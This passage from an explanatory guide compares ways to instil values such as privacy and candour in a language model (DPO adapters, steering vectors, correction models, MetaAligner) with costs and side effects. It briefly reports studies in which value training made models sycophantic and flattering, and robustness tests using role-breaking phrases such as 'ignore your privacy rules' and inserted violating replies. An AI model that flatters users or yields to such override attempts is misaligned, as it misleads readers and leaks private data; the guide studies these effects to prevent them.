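Maiya and colleagues added two terms to the DPO loss. One penalises drifting too far from the starting model. The other rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers and can fall while both become less likely.

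Next, the partly trained model answered ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each. One prompt, for example, asked for a biography covering its beliefs and values. The model also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. The team then trained a second adapter to imitate these 12,000 texts and merged it with the first.

This step is meant to teach details that the constitution leaves out, so it carries a risk for the library. If the model describes itself as "protective of readers" and turns that into a habit of withholding opening hours, the training will reinforce a value that no librarian wrote. The librarians would have to read a sample of these texts as carefully as they read the critiques in their synthetic pairs.

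### How well the adapters worked

To see how the characters had changed, Maiya and colleagues gave each model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. A judge guessed the choice from the model's answer. They repeated this 25,000 times with about 150 traits and ranked the traits by how often the model chose them. Before training, the three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, the average was 0.87, so the same text led different models to similar preferences.

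They also tested whether the characters persisted across 500 prompts with added instructions meant to break them, such as one to drop any role-play and answer naturally. They then checked whether a classifier could identify the character from the answer. Characters set only by a prompt often disappeared. Those produced by steering vectors persisted much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen, and the trained adapters were the most reliable on average.

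In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation and the trained model had to continue it. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO step only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and self-description | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

A judge also compared the coherence of answers from the fully trained models with answers from other methods. These are the trained models' win rates:

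| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution in the prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steering vector | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| DPO step only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the preferred answers for training, so it may have favoured answers like its own. Even so, it found little difference between the trained Gemma and a prompted one. The 56.5% has a standard error of 6.2 points. If the upstream model follows instructions well, the prompt could be nearly as good.

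In tests by Maiya and colleagues, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character, even though that character's constitution calls for candour and hard truths. The drop, about four standard errors, casts some doubt on their report that only the malicious character lost general ability. Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose from 59.5% to 70.2%, so the training changed more than the model's manner.

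They acknowledge that all their models have fewer than 10 billion parameters and that using models as evaluators may introduce bias and circularity, so they recommend checks by people and other judges. They haven't established why the self-descriptions help.

For the library, the main gap is that the tests only checked whether a classifier could recognise a character, and a sarcastic tone is easy to recognise. The privacy principle concerns what an answer reveals, and an adapter could learn to sound discreet while still mentioning the books on bankruptcy. The robustness results make an adapter worth trying against readers who write "ignore your privacy rules", but the librarians would have to count actual breaches to find out whether it protects privacy.

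### A steering vector from contrasting answers

A steering vector can come from the same pairs without any training. Liu and colleagues describe a recipe from Chen and colleagues (2025) that starts with answers supporting a value and answers opposing it. The upstream model reads them all, and the team records the activations $h_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

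$$v_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{supporting}} - \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{opposing}}$$

While the model writes, the team adds a multiple of the vector to its activations:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \lambda v_\ell$$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the averages are (0.9, 0.2) for discreet answers and (0.5, 0.4) for indiscreet ones, the vector is their difference, (0.4, −0.2). With $\lambda = 2$, the model's activations shift by (0.8, −0.4) at every token. The team tries the vectors from different layers on new questions and keeps the one that changes behaviour most.

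Running the model over the answers once takes roughly a ninth of the computing needed to train all its weights on them three times, although testing different layers and strengths takes more. In use, the extra computing is negligible. For Llama 3.1 8B, it is a few thousand additions per token, compared with about 16 billion operations for the rest of the model.

The strength of a steering vector is hard to set. In an example from Maiya and colleagues, a steering vector for sarcasm made Llama answer a question about vaccines with long strings of hyphenated words in capitals. They also cite two earlier studies in which stronger steering was associated with lower scores on general tests.

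A fixed vector has a further weakness for the privacy principle, because it shifts the model's activations in the same way whether a reader asks about a neighbour's loans or her own. Later layers may respond differently to the two questions, but the method doesn't train the model to recognise when discretion is appropriate. An adapter trained on the library's borderline cases can learn that distinction.

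*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) explains mathematically why fine-tuning and steering differ. A block of layers takes an input $x$ and outputs $x + F(x)$. Fine-tuning the block changes $F$, while steering after the block acts on the whole sum, including the unchanged $x$. Each can therefore produce changes that the other cannot. Training both together gave better results than either alone, so the librarians could combine them if an adapter isn't quite good enough.

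A team can also write the effect of steering into the model's weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) did this with five open models of up to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on other data. The edits to the weights remained, but in some runs the old behaviour returned. If the librarians fine-tune their model on new catalogue questions, they should test its privacy again, even if they haven't changed the steering.

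### The difference between two fine-tuned models

Fierro and Roger (2026) apply the idea of contrast to weights instead of activations, in a method that Liu and colleagues also used. The team fine-tunes one copy of the upstream model on the value-supporting answers and another on the opposing answers, then subtracts the second set of weights from the first. It can add a multiple of the difference to the original model:

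$$W' = W + \lambda\,(W_{\text{supporting}} - W_{\text{opposing}})$$

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and becomes 0.58 in the discreet copy and 0.55 in the indiscreet one. Training raised it in both copies, perhaps because both learned to write about libraries. The subtraction removes that shared change and leaves 0.03, which is more likely to relate to discretion. With $\lambda = 1$, the new weight is 0.53.

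The subtraction removes only what the two sets of answers have in common. If the discreet answers are also longer, the difference will include length, as it would in a steering vector.

The method requires two rounds of fine-tuning, but the modified model needs no extra compute to run, and the team can adjust $\lambda$ without retraining. Liu and colleagues used both weight differences and steering vectors to predict the side effects of training, so their results don't show which of the two more reliably changes an upstream model's behaviour.

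### A reward model that guides the answer

A reward model can influence the upstream model's output without changing the upstream model's weights. The simplest way is to sample several answers and return the one the reward model scores highest. The library's inspector could do the scoring, and the method needs only text from the upstream model.

This selection can't produce an answer that the upstream model never writes. If half of the model's answers to the birthday question breach privacy, the chance that four independent samples all do is $0.5^4$, or about 6%. If 90% of its answers do, the chance is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. When all four breach privacy, even a perfect inspector has nothing acceptable to choose, but a correction model could still repair one of them.

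Ji and colleagues compared their correction model with picking the best of five or ten answers from each of eight open upstream models. The correction model did better on average on all seven measures. Its lead was larger over the best of ten than over the best of five on every measure, although the best of ten should be harder to beat. The selection step was probably not picking better answers reliably, so the comparison is weak evidence against selection with a good reward model.

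A team can also guide the answer as the upstream model writes it. The formula for the best model in RLHF multiplies the original probability by an exponential of the reward, and the same rule can apply to the next token $t$:

$$p'(t) \propto p(t)\, e^{r(t)/\beta}$$

Suppose the upstream model has written "I" and gives "see" a probability of 0.8, as in "I see she has reserved two books", and "can't" a probability of 0.2. A reward model scores the two continuations at −3 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, the adjusted values are about 0.04 and 0.54, and normalizing them raises the probability of "can't" to 0.93.

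The reward model has to score unfinished answers, although it was trained on pairs of complete ones. An opening such as "I see" could begin a harmful or a harmless reply. A team could add shortened answers to the training data, but it would have to decide how to score such openings.

Ji and colleagues mention a related method, Inference-Time Policy Adapters (2023), in which a small model multiplies the upstream model's probabilities directly. Both versions need the full set of those probabilities at every step, which many paid interfaces don't provide.

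### What the training ratios count

A simple count of computer memory exactly reproduces the training ratios Ji and colleagues report, 11.25 for DPO and 22.5 for RLHF, though they don't show how they calculated them.

In a common training setup, each weight that changes takes up 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (which tells the software how to change it) and 12 for the optimiser's records. A frozen weight takes up only 2. Ji and colleagues assume that all the models in RLHF are the same size, which gives these totals:

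| Method | Models that change | Frozen models | Memory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction model, 7B | 1 × 7B | None | 112 GB | 1 |
| DPO, 70B | 1 × 70B | 1 × 70B | 1,260 GB | 11.25 |
| RLHF, 70B | 2 × 70B | 2 × 70B | 2,520 GB | 22.5 |

The same count gives their ratios of 1.125 and 2.25 for a 7-billion-parameter upstream model.

Memory determines what hardware a team needs, but not how long training takes. For DPO, comparing operations gives a similar result to comparing memory. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per weight to read or write a token and six to train on it. For a pair of 300-token answers, full DPO trains on 600 tokens and reads them again with the reference model, which takes 336 trillion operations on a 70-billion-parameter model. Training the 7-billion-parameter correction model on the same pair takes about 25 trillion, so full DPO takes roughly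 13 times as many operations. RLHF would need more computation than its memory use would lead one to expect, because the model must also write new answers throughout training.

Both ratios exclude the work of making the data, which for Ji and colleagues included thousands of handwritten corrections. They also assume that training changes all of the upstream model's weights. Training a rank-64 adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model instead changes roughly 0.8 billion weights. The frozen model needs 140 GB and the adapter about 13 GB, and DPO needs no second copy of the model as a reference. The total of 153 GB is only 1.4 times the 112 GB for the correction model.

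The librarians could train the correction model through an adapter too, which would take about 17 GB, plus working memory for the text. It would then fit on a single graphics card. With an adapter, the 70-billion-parameter model would still need several cards, but a modest rented machine would be enough.

### The cost of each answer

Training happens once, but a correction model runs again for every answer. By the same rule of thumb, a 70-billion-parameter upstream model writes a 300-token answer with

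$$300 \times 2 \times 70 \text{ billion} = 42 \text{ trillion operations.}$$

A 7-billion-parameter correction model reads those 300 tokens and writes about 300 more:

$$(300 + 300) \times 2 \times 7 \text{ billion} = 8.4 \text{ trillion operations.}$$

That adds 20%, leaving aside the short question. If the inspector flags 140 of 1,000 answers, as in the earlier example, and only those go to the correction model, the average overhead falls to about 3%. The overhead also falls if the upstream model reasons at length before answering. With 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, which the correction model doesn't need to read, even correcting every answer adds less than 2%.

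The same correction model triples the computing when the upstream model has only 7 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues suggest such combinations as a faster alternative to larger models. They found that Llama2-7B-Chat with their 7-billion-parameter module did better than Llama2-13B-Chat alone, but the combination takes 12.6 trillion operations for a 300-token answer, compared with 7.8 trillion for the larger model. In their more convincing example, a 13-billion-parameter model with a module of the same size came close to Llama2-70B-Chat with a little over half the computing.

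Users will notice the delay more than the extra computation. Suppose the upstream model writes 30 tokens a second and the correction model writes 100. A 300-token answer then takes 10 seconds to write and another 3 to correct. The correction model has to read the whole answer before it starts, so the screen stays empty for the 10 seconds in which the reader could otherwise have watched the answer appear. Correcting one sentence at a time would shorten that wait.

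Reflect can also delay the answer, and it takes more computation. With the SafeRLHF principles, it adds 2,975 tokens, which would take up to 417 trillion operations on a 70-billion-parameter model, about 50 times what the correction model adds. The total may be lower because the principles are the same each time, so the software can reuse much of the work of reading them.

For a small service, though, the correction model can cost more than Reflect even though it uses less computation. Suppose the library answers 50 questions a day through a paid interface that charges $5 per million tokens. Reflect's extra tokens would cost about $22 a month. Renting a machine for the correction model at $1 an hour would cost $720 a month, and the machine would be idle most of the time. At these prices, the correction model becomes cheaper only above about 1,600 questions a day, unless the library already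 owns a suitable computer.

Selecting the best of five answers takes five times the computation from the upstream model, but it can generate all five at once, so the reader doesn't wait much longer than for one. Guiding each token with a 7-billion-parameter model adds about 10% more computation if that model makes one prediction per step, or about 100% if it scores ten possible tokens separately.

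### Choosing a form

If the librarians use a paid interface and have few questions, they should put the principles in the prompt and add Reflect if too many breaches remain. A correction model is worth considering if they have many questions or expect to change upstream models often. If they run one open model and plan to keep it, an adapter trained on the same pairs is probably the better choice, since it adds no delay. They could try a steering vector first because it takes little work to test.

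The running costs below are for a 300-token answer from a 70-billion-parameter upstream model, except for Reflect, where they are Bell and colleagues' measurements.

| Form | Access needed | Training cost | Running cost | Reuse across upstream models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in the prompt | Text | None | Reading the principles | Any model that follows instructions |
| Reflect | Text | None | 3.7 to 5 times the tokens of the prompt alone | Any model that can assess its own answers |
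| Best of five answers | Text | A small inspector | About 5 times the computing, little extra delay | Any model that sometimes answers well |
| Correction model, 7B | Text | 112 GB of memory, or about 17 GB with an adapter | About 20% more computing, and the user waits for both models | Any model, with uneven gains |
| Reward-guided decoding, 7B | Probabilities of the next token | A reward model that can score unfinished answers | About 10% to 100% more computing | Easiest between models that divide text into the same tokens |
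| Adapter | Weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | About 153 GB of memory | None once merged | Only the model it was trained on |
| Steering vector | Activations | Reading the answers and testing strengths | Almost none | Only the model it came from |
| Weight difference | Weights | Two rounds of fine-tuning | None once added | The same model, perhaps close relatives |

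## Combining several values and finding side effects

The librarians want privacy, candour and evenness in the same answer. They could train a correction model for each value and run them in turn, or train one module for all three. Either way, improving an answer on one value may make it worse on another.

### Passing an answer through several correction models

Ngweta and colleagues ran their ethical, factuality and helpful correction models together, calling the group a squad. The inspector for each value scores the upstream model's answer, and that value's correction model is needed if the score is below 0.5. The correction models run in order of their values' average inspector scores over a batch of answers, lowest first. After each correction, all the inspectors score the new text, and the next correction model runs only if its value still scores below 0.5.

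A library website answers one question at a time, so each batch would be a single answer. Suppose a reader asks what her neighbour has been reading about the proposed bypass road, and whether the road is a good idea. The scores might develop like this:

| Stage | Text | Privacy | Evenness | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | He has borrowed two books on traffic noise. The bypass will double the traffic, and nobody sensible supports it. | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
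| After the privacy correction | I can't share anything about another reader's account. The bypass will double the traffic, and nobody sensible supports it. | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| After the evenness correction | I can't share anything about another reader's account. Supporters of the bypass expect quieter streets in the centre, and opponents expect more traffic overall. Forecasts differ on how much. | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

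The original answer needed all three corrections, but the evenness model has already replaced the false certainty about traffic before the third model, for candour, is due to run. The answer now scores 0.64 for candour, so the third model doesn't run.

Each correction model runs at most once per answer. If candour had still scored below 0.5, its correction model might have added that the evidence for one side is thin, and evenness might have fallen to 0.45. The inspectors score the text again after the last correction, but the procedure moves on to the next answer whatever the scores are. The librarians could send a fixed reply, or pass the question to a colleague, whenever the final privacy score is below 0.5.

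Ngweta and colleagues report that the squad consistently beat all the systems they compared it with. For the correction models built on Phi-2, the largest gains were over base models without alignment training. GPT-4 preferred the squad's answers to Llama-2-70B's originals in 82.7% of comparisons. But the helpful correction model did just as well when it rewrote every answer alone:

| Upstream model | Squad | Helpful model alone |
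|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 84.0% | 86.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 82.7% | 82.8% |

If both tests used the same mix of questions, the other two correction models did not improve GPT-4's overall verdict. They may still have mattered, because a rare ethical fault hardly affects a verdict averaged over everything. A library that tested its squad this way could miss a privacy correction model that does nothing.

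### Values that help or hinder one another

Ngweta and colleagues also used their artificial data to study how two values interact. At each step, the simulation applied the correction for the value with the lower inspector score, stopping when both scores exceeded 0.9 or after five steps. They followed one input through three versions of the data. When the values were independent, the answer needed both corrections. When each value helped the other, one correction was enough. When the values conflicted, five steps did not bring both scores above 0.9.

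To see why, suppose each correction moves an answer one unit towards its own value and $c$ units towards the other, and the answer must move at least 0.9 units towards each value. Each pair below gives the progress towards the two values.

| Relation | $c$ | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 (target reached) | |
| Helpful | 0.95 | 1, 0.95 (target reached) | | |
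| Conflicting | −0.8 | 1, −0.8 | 0.2, 0.2 | 1.4, −0.4 |

In the last row, every second correction undoes most of the previous one. Both values still gain 0.2 units every two steps, so they would reach the target at step ten. Rewriting a real answer ten times would be slow and would probably garble it. With $c = -1$, each correction would exactly cancel the previous one, and the two values would never both reach the target.

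The real correction models looked more like the helpful case. On Llama-2-70B's answers, most of the improvement in all three inspectors' scores came with the first correction. The helpful correction model raised all three scores considerably, while the ethical and factuality models mainly raised the scores for their own values.

The inspectors' scores may make the values look more compatible than they are. If Falcon-40B's corrected answers were usually longer than its first ones, all three inspectors could have learned to reward length, and a single wordy correction would then raise every score. Having the inspectors score the padded answers that the librarians wrote to test their judge would test for this.

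For the library, evenness and candour are the values most likely to conflict, since an honest account of weak evidence can look one-sided. Changing the order of the correction models doesn't resolve the conflict, but it affects which value prevails, because the last model can undo earlier corrections. Ngweta and colleagues' rule corrects the worst-scoring value first, so it would fix a serious privacy breach early, and a later rewrite could bring the breach back. The librarians would be safer always running the privacy model last.

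Every extra correction also requires more computing. In the earlier estimate, a 7-billion-parameter correction model added 20% to the computing for an answer from a 70-billion-parameter upstream model. Three in a row would add 60%, and the reader would have to wait for all three to finish.

### One correction model for many objectives

*MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the sequence with one correction model that receives its objectives in words. The prompt contains the question, the answer and a list of aspects to improve, each with a one-sentence description. The description of fairness, for example, says that the answer should avoid one-sided arguments and consider different points of view. A user can change the objectives by editing the list.

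The training data comes from preference pairs labelled separately for each objective, and the module can learn corrections in both directions from one pair. In one example, a user asks an assistant which place in Asia it likes. One answer names Thailand and Japan for their culture, and the other names Kolkata and perhaps Xi'an. Reward models scored the first higher for helpfulness and harmlessness and the second higher for humour. The module therefore learns to turn the Kolkata answer into the Thailand answer when prompted for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to do the reverse when prompted for humour.

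The example also shows a weakness, because Yang and colleagues count harmlessness scores of 2.17 and 2.15 as a preference. If these are Bradley-Terry scores, there is only a 50.5% chance that a person would find the Thailand answer less harmful. The librarians could require a minimum gap for each value, as Liu and colleagues did when they relabelled public data.

The module first learns to copy an answer, as in Ji and colleagues' warm-up. It then learns to turn an answer into another that is equally good on the listed objectives, and finally to turn worse answers into better ones. Leaving out the middle stage lowered the 7-billion-parameter module's average win rate by 3.5 points on each of two datasets. Leaving out the copying stage lowered it by less than one point, so copying may matter less than Ji and colleagues' results suggest.

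Yang and colleagues tested modules of three sizes on ten upstream models. GPT-4 compared the answers, before and after correction, with the dataset's reference answers on one objective at a time. On UltraFeedback, win rates for honesty rose by an average of 11 points with the 1.1-billion-parameter module, 34 with the 7-billion and 44 with the 13-billion. GPT-4 had also supplied the preference labels in that dataset, so the modules were partly learning their evaluator's preferences.

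Yang and colleagues compared their module with one they trained using Ji and colleagues' method, with a single objective per dataset. On those two objectives, the 7-billion-parameter modules scored about the same (82.0% and 81.9% for helpfulness, 51.3% and 52.4% for following instructions), so adding objectives barely changed performance on the original one. On the other five, the module with several objectives scored 4 to 18 points higher. They did not compare it with a squad, so it is unclear from these results whether one module for three values works better than three modules in sequence.

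### Objectives that were not in the training data

Because the objectives are text, a user can add one that the module never trained on. Yang and colleagues tested this on 2,700 questions and Llama2-70B-Chat's answers to them. They began with the four objectives from training and added six new ones, one at a time: being specific, factual, readable, fair, free of repetition and concise.

The 7-billion-parameter module raised the win rate by 25.2 points for being specific, 14.5 for being factual and 17.5 for being readable. With all ten objectives in the prompt, it improved on the original answers by an average of 14.3 points across the six new objectives. Larger modules did considerably better on these six. The smallest module gained little on most of them, while the average win rate was 48.5% for the 7-billion-parameter module and 61.3% for the 13-billion one.

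Several of the six new objectives are similar to the old ones. A module trained on "honest" and "truthful" has already learned something like "factual", and "specific" overlaps with "helpful". None of the six resembles the library's rule about borrowing records, which depends on decisions that don't fit in a one-sentence description. The results suggest that the librarians could add a general quality such as brevity by describing it in words, but they would be unwise to add privacy that way.

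Adding "fair", the closest of the six values to the library's evenness, improved fairness for the two larger modules but had the side effect of making their answers less readable and less factual. A module that covers several points of view has more to fit into an answer, and it may include claims that don't deserve space.

Stating objectives in words also creates a security problem, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who can edit the list of objectives can ask for sexism as easily as for fairness. The library would have to keep the list where readers can't change it.

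### The claimed saving in GPU hours

*MetaAligner* claims that its method saves up to 93.63% of GPU training hours compared with previous methods. This matches the difference in the table below between the smallest module, which took 120.48 hours, and RLHF with several rewards, which took 1,892.3. In the table, the upstream model is Llama2-7B-Chat, the hours cover both datasets, and the win rates are averages over the objectives.

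| Method | GPU hours | Win rate, Anthropic's data | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with several rewards | 1,892.3 | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| DPO with several objectives | 405.9 | 69.0% | 34.1% |
| Imitation training with scores in the prompt | 247.3 | 72.7% | 31.5% |
| Ji and colleagues' method, 7B, one objective | 236.8 | 74.7% | 43.2% |
| MetaAligner, 1.1B | 120.5 | 71.5% | 28.3% |
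| MetaAligner, 7B | 242.7 | 80.8% | 49.8% |
| MetaAligner, 13B | 403.4 | 82.7% | 61.8% |

The saving therefore comes from comparing the module that took the fewest hours with the alternative that took the most, and that module had the lowest win rate on UltraFeedback. The 7-billion-parameter module, which had much better results, took 87% fewer hours than RLHF but only 2% fewer than imitation training. The RLHF total also includes training seven reward models, one for each objective. MetaAligner's labels came from ready-made reward models and GPT-4, which others had already paid to train.

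The saving grows when a team changes its upstream model, as it does with Ji and colleagues' module. For a team with a single small upstream model, the quality of MetaAligner's answers is a better reason to choose it than the saving.

### Measuring the effects of one value on 65 others

Neither the squad nor MetaAligner shows what happens to values that nobody listed. Liu and colleagues studied this by training models on one of 49 values at a time and measuring how each model's behaviour changed on 66 values. They used four base models (Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 8 and 30 billion). They trained each model with DPO on relabelled public pairs and, separately, by imitation of synthetic answers. The results fill eight tables, one for each combination of base model and training method. Each table has a row for each trained value and a column for each measured value,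 giving 3,234 effects.

To measure the effects, they had a model write situations in which two values recommend different actions. In one, a gardener demands a definite answer on whether to prune roses before the first frost, although the right answer depends on local conditions. The assistant can give a firm answer or admit that it isn't sure. After filtering, they had 11,188 situations, or about 340 for each value. A judge model scored how well each response followed the value, and the average score is the model's adherence $a$, between 0 and 1.

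If training changes the adherence from $a$ to $a'$, the effect is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \geq a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A rise in adherence is divided by the room for improvement, $1-a$, and a fall is divided by the starting adherence, $a$. If adherence rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the effect is $0.15/0.60 = 0.25$. If it falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the effect is $-0.10/0.40 = -0.25$. An earlier version of the score divided both rises and falls by $1-a$, which gave absurd results when adherence fell for values the model already followed well. A fall from 0.95 to 0.30 would have scored −13, whereas the new formula gives −0.68.

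For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO, side effects were on average more than half as large as the intended effect. The average effect was 0.33 on the trained value and 0.18 on any other value, ignoring direction. In the worst case, training on one value removed 79% of the model's adherence to another.

These situations measure a model's priorities by making two values compete, so when a model favours one value more often, another usually scores lower. A model that hedges more in the pruning example scores lower on decisiveness, but it might still answer simple questions directly when no other value competes. The scores therefore probably overstate how much damage readers would see in everyday questions.

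The pattern of side effects was similar across models trained with the same method. Their tables had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order of effects from largest to smallest. Between DPO and imitation training, the correlations were only 0.58 to 0.69. Some of the agreement within a method may come from the data, because those models also used the same kind of data for each value. The librarians would use the same pairs for every model, so they could train a small model to find the likely side effects before training a larger one. Liu and colleagues changed the answering model itself, as an adapter does, but a correction model may behave differently because it starts from a finished answer.

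### Predicting side effects before training

Testing every combination of values soon becomes too expensive, so Liu and colleagues looked for a way to predict side effects. They represented each value as a list of numbers and compared values by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. If similar values have similar effects, training on one should help the other.

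The similarity between two values' written descriptions, measured with a text embedding model, had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. The best methods used the upstream model's activations and reached about 0.45. One of them used steering vectors made from answers that support and oppose each value.

In the earlier example, the steering vector for discretion was (0.4, −0.2). If the vector for evenness were (0.3, 0.1), its similarity to the discretion vector would be 0.71, so training on discretion would probably help evenness. If the vector for candour were (0.1, 0.3), the similarity would be −0.14, and the librarians should watch candour closely.

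A correlation of 0.45 is useful for deciding what to test, but it leaves about four-fifths of the variation in the ranks unexplained. Some of that is unavoidable, because similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects depend on which value is trained. For example, training on privacy may reduce helpfulness, while training on helpfulness has no effect on privacy. The best possible symmetrical measure would therefore have reached a correlation of only 0.89.

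The failure of descriptions to predict side effects matters more for a small team, because people naturally check a list of principles by reading it for contradictions. Two principles can sound unrelated and still change the same behaviour. Comparing the text of example answers predicted side effects better than comparing descriptions did, though not as well as comparing activations did. The librarians can therefore learn something about side effects by comparing their contrasting answers, even if their upstream model is behind a paid interface. They might also use activations from an open model, since the similarities between values were much the same in all the models tested (an average correlation of 0.84).

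Generic examples were enough for these predictions. Using the actual training pairs to make the steering vectors helped only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance. A team can therefore check a proposed value before generating thousands of pairs for it.

Liu and colleagues also used the vectors to sort 266 values, drawn from a study of real conversations with Claude, into four groups: emotional support and relationships, rigorous work, the welfare of society and third parties, and honesty and professional norms. These groups matched the measured side effects better than two existing classifications did. But groups made with a different model agreed with them only modestly, so a value near the boundary between two groups could be placed in either.

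### Coherent sets of values

Liu and colleagues define the coherence of a set of values as the average similarity between their steering vectors, taken over all pairs. Coherence is higher when the vectors point in similar directions. The three invented vectors above have pairwise similarities of 0.71, −0.14 and 0.60 (the last for evenness and candour), so their coherence is 0.39.

They expected models trained on coherent sets of values to keep to those values better under pressure. To test this, they drew 64 sets of six values that varied widely in coherence and trained a copy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on each, with 2,000 preference pairs per value. They then gave each model a question to which its values applied, inserted a reply that violated them as if the model had written it, and added a user message saying "Tell me more". In the library example, the inserted reply might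 reveal that a neighbour has borrowed books on bankruptcy. A robust model would not go on to give the titles.

More coherent sets resisted better. The correlation was 0.43, or 0.58 and 0.62 with two other ways of scoring resistance. Coherence calculated from written descriptions was not reliably related to resistance (0.12).

The coherent sets may have resisted better simply because their models were trained on more examples of each kind of behaviour, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. Six similar values amount to 12,000 examples of roughly one kind of behaviour, while six different values get 2,000 examples each. If so, the librarians could make up for low coherence with more data. They shouldn't drop a value they need because it fits badly with the others, but a low coherence figure is a reason to test the combination with inserted replies like the one about bankruptcy.

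### When good values bring flattery and errors

Some side effects are hard to foresee because the added value sounds harmless. For example, training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, yet few people would object to the "nurturing, caring, and loving language" that Ngweta and colleagues request in their ethical principles.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models on answers rewritten in a warmer tone. They instructed the rewriter to offer reassurance and validate the user's feelings, while keeping every factual detail and adding little. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the warmer models still made more mistakes on general and medical questions and became more sycophantic. Liu and colleagues add that such models were more likely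 to promote conspiracy theories or give problematic advice.

If the rewriter followed its instructions, the training answers contained no new factual errors, and a line-by-line check would have found nothing wrong. One possible explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, and a model trained on their style picks up that habit too. A correction model may be safer because it receives an answer that already contains the facts and can leave them unchanged. But it could still soften "that date is wrong" so much that the reader goes on believing the date.

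Arora and colleagues looked for similar effects across 15 values, including empathy, honesty, privacy and, for comparison, deception and violence. They searched four public preference datasets for pairs in which exactly one answer expressed a given value, and marked that answer as preferred regardless of the original label. They then trained adapters with DPO on eight open models.

Training on one value changed how often the models expressed related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values had the welcome side effect of making the models safer. But training on all the values, positive and negative, made the models use more human-like language and become more validating and sycophantic.

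That last result is odd if each value's effects come from its meaning, since deception and empathy have little in common. The cause may be something the training runs shared, such as preference data with many chatty, agreeable answers. If so, a team that found more flattery after training on privacy might wrongly blame the privacy principle for an effect of the dataset.

The labels also limit what these experiments can show about particular values. Mistral-Instruct, a small model, labeled each answer with the values it expressed, and three people checked samples. They confirmed 77% of the privacy labels and 84% of the honesty labels, but only 38% of the empathy labels. Arora and colleagues attribute the low figure to empathy being so common in chatbot answers that people no longer notice it. Some of the effects they report for "empathy" may therefore come from something else.

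Arora and colleagues found 6,425 public pairs that differed in privacy and 2,628 that differed in discretion. Few will concern borrowing records, but the library could use them to supplement the synthetic pairs with answers from other models.

### What to measure before adding a value

Suppose the library already has a privacy module and wants to add candour. The librarians should write test questions for every value they care about, including qualities they have no intention of training, and record the current system's results. Then they train a trial version on the candour pairs and repeat the test. With Liu and colleagues' score, the outcome might look like this:

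| Behaviour | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Treats contested questions evenly | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Gives plain answers to settled questions | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| Keeps a correct answer when the reader objects | 0.70 | 0.63 | −0.10 |
| Protects other readers' privacy | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |

The third row shows the most likely side effect of training for candour, because a model that learns to express doubt may also express it about settled facts, such as the opening hours. The librarians would look for settled questions in the training data and add examples that keep the answers to them unchanged. The fourth row tests for flattery. Its questions need to come from a reader who is upset or confidently wrong, since a model that flatters people may still answer neutral questions well.

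The small change in the last row means that breaches rose from 10% of test answers to 12%, an increase of a fifth. For a value that the system already follows well, the librarians should count failures as well as calculate the score. They would also need more than 3,800 different questions for each version to tell 88% from 90% reliably, although asking both versions the same questions usually reduces that number.

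Developers can separate the effect of training for candour from the effect of training in general by training another trial version on the same number of pairs, chosen without regard to candour. If flattery rises equally in both versions, the cause is the data or the method, and rewriting the candour principle won't help.

The librarians should test the complete system. In a squad, a candour module that works well alone may undo a privacy correction, and the librarians would see this only by scoring answers after the last step. Three values can affect one another in six ways, counting each direction separately, and a fourth value adds six more. Steering vectors or example answers can suggest which of these effects to test most heavily, but because the prediction can be as weak as 0.45, the librarians should test all of them at least briefly.

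Before seeing the results, they should also decide what they will accept. The library might allow answers that are slightly less plain in return for candour, but no increase in privacy breaches. Otherwise, they may be tempted to excuse a loss on one value because the new one improved so much.

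## Testing whether the module holds the intended values

Suppose a judge prefers the answers of the library's finished privacy module to the upstream model's in 80% of comparisons. The training pairs may still have expressed politeness more than privacy, or the module may have learned only part of what they expressed. It may fail on questions unlike those in training. Readers may also object to the rule, however well the module follows it. Each possibility needs its own test:

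| Question | Test |
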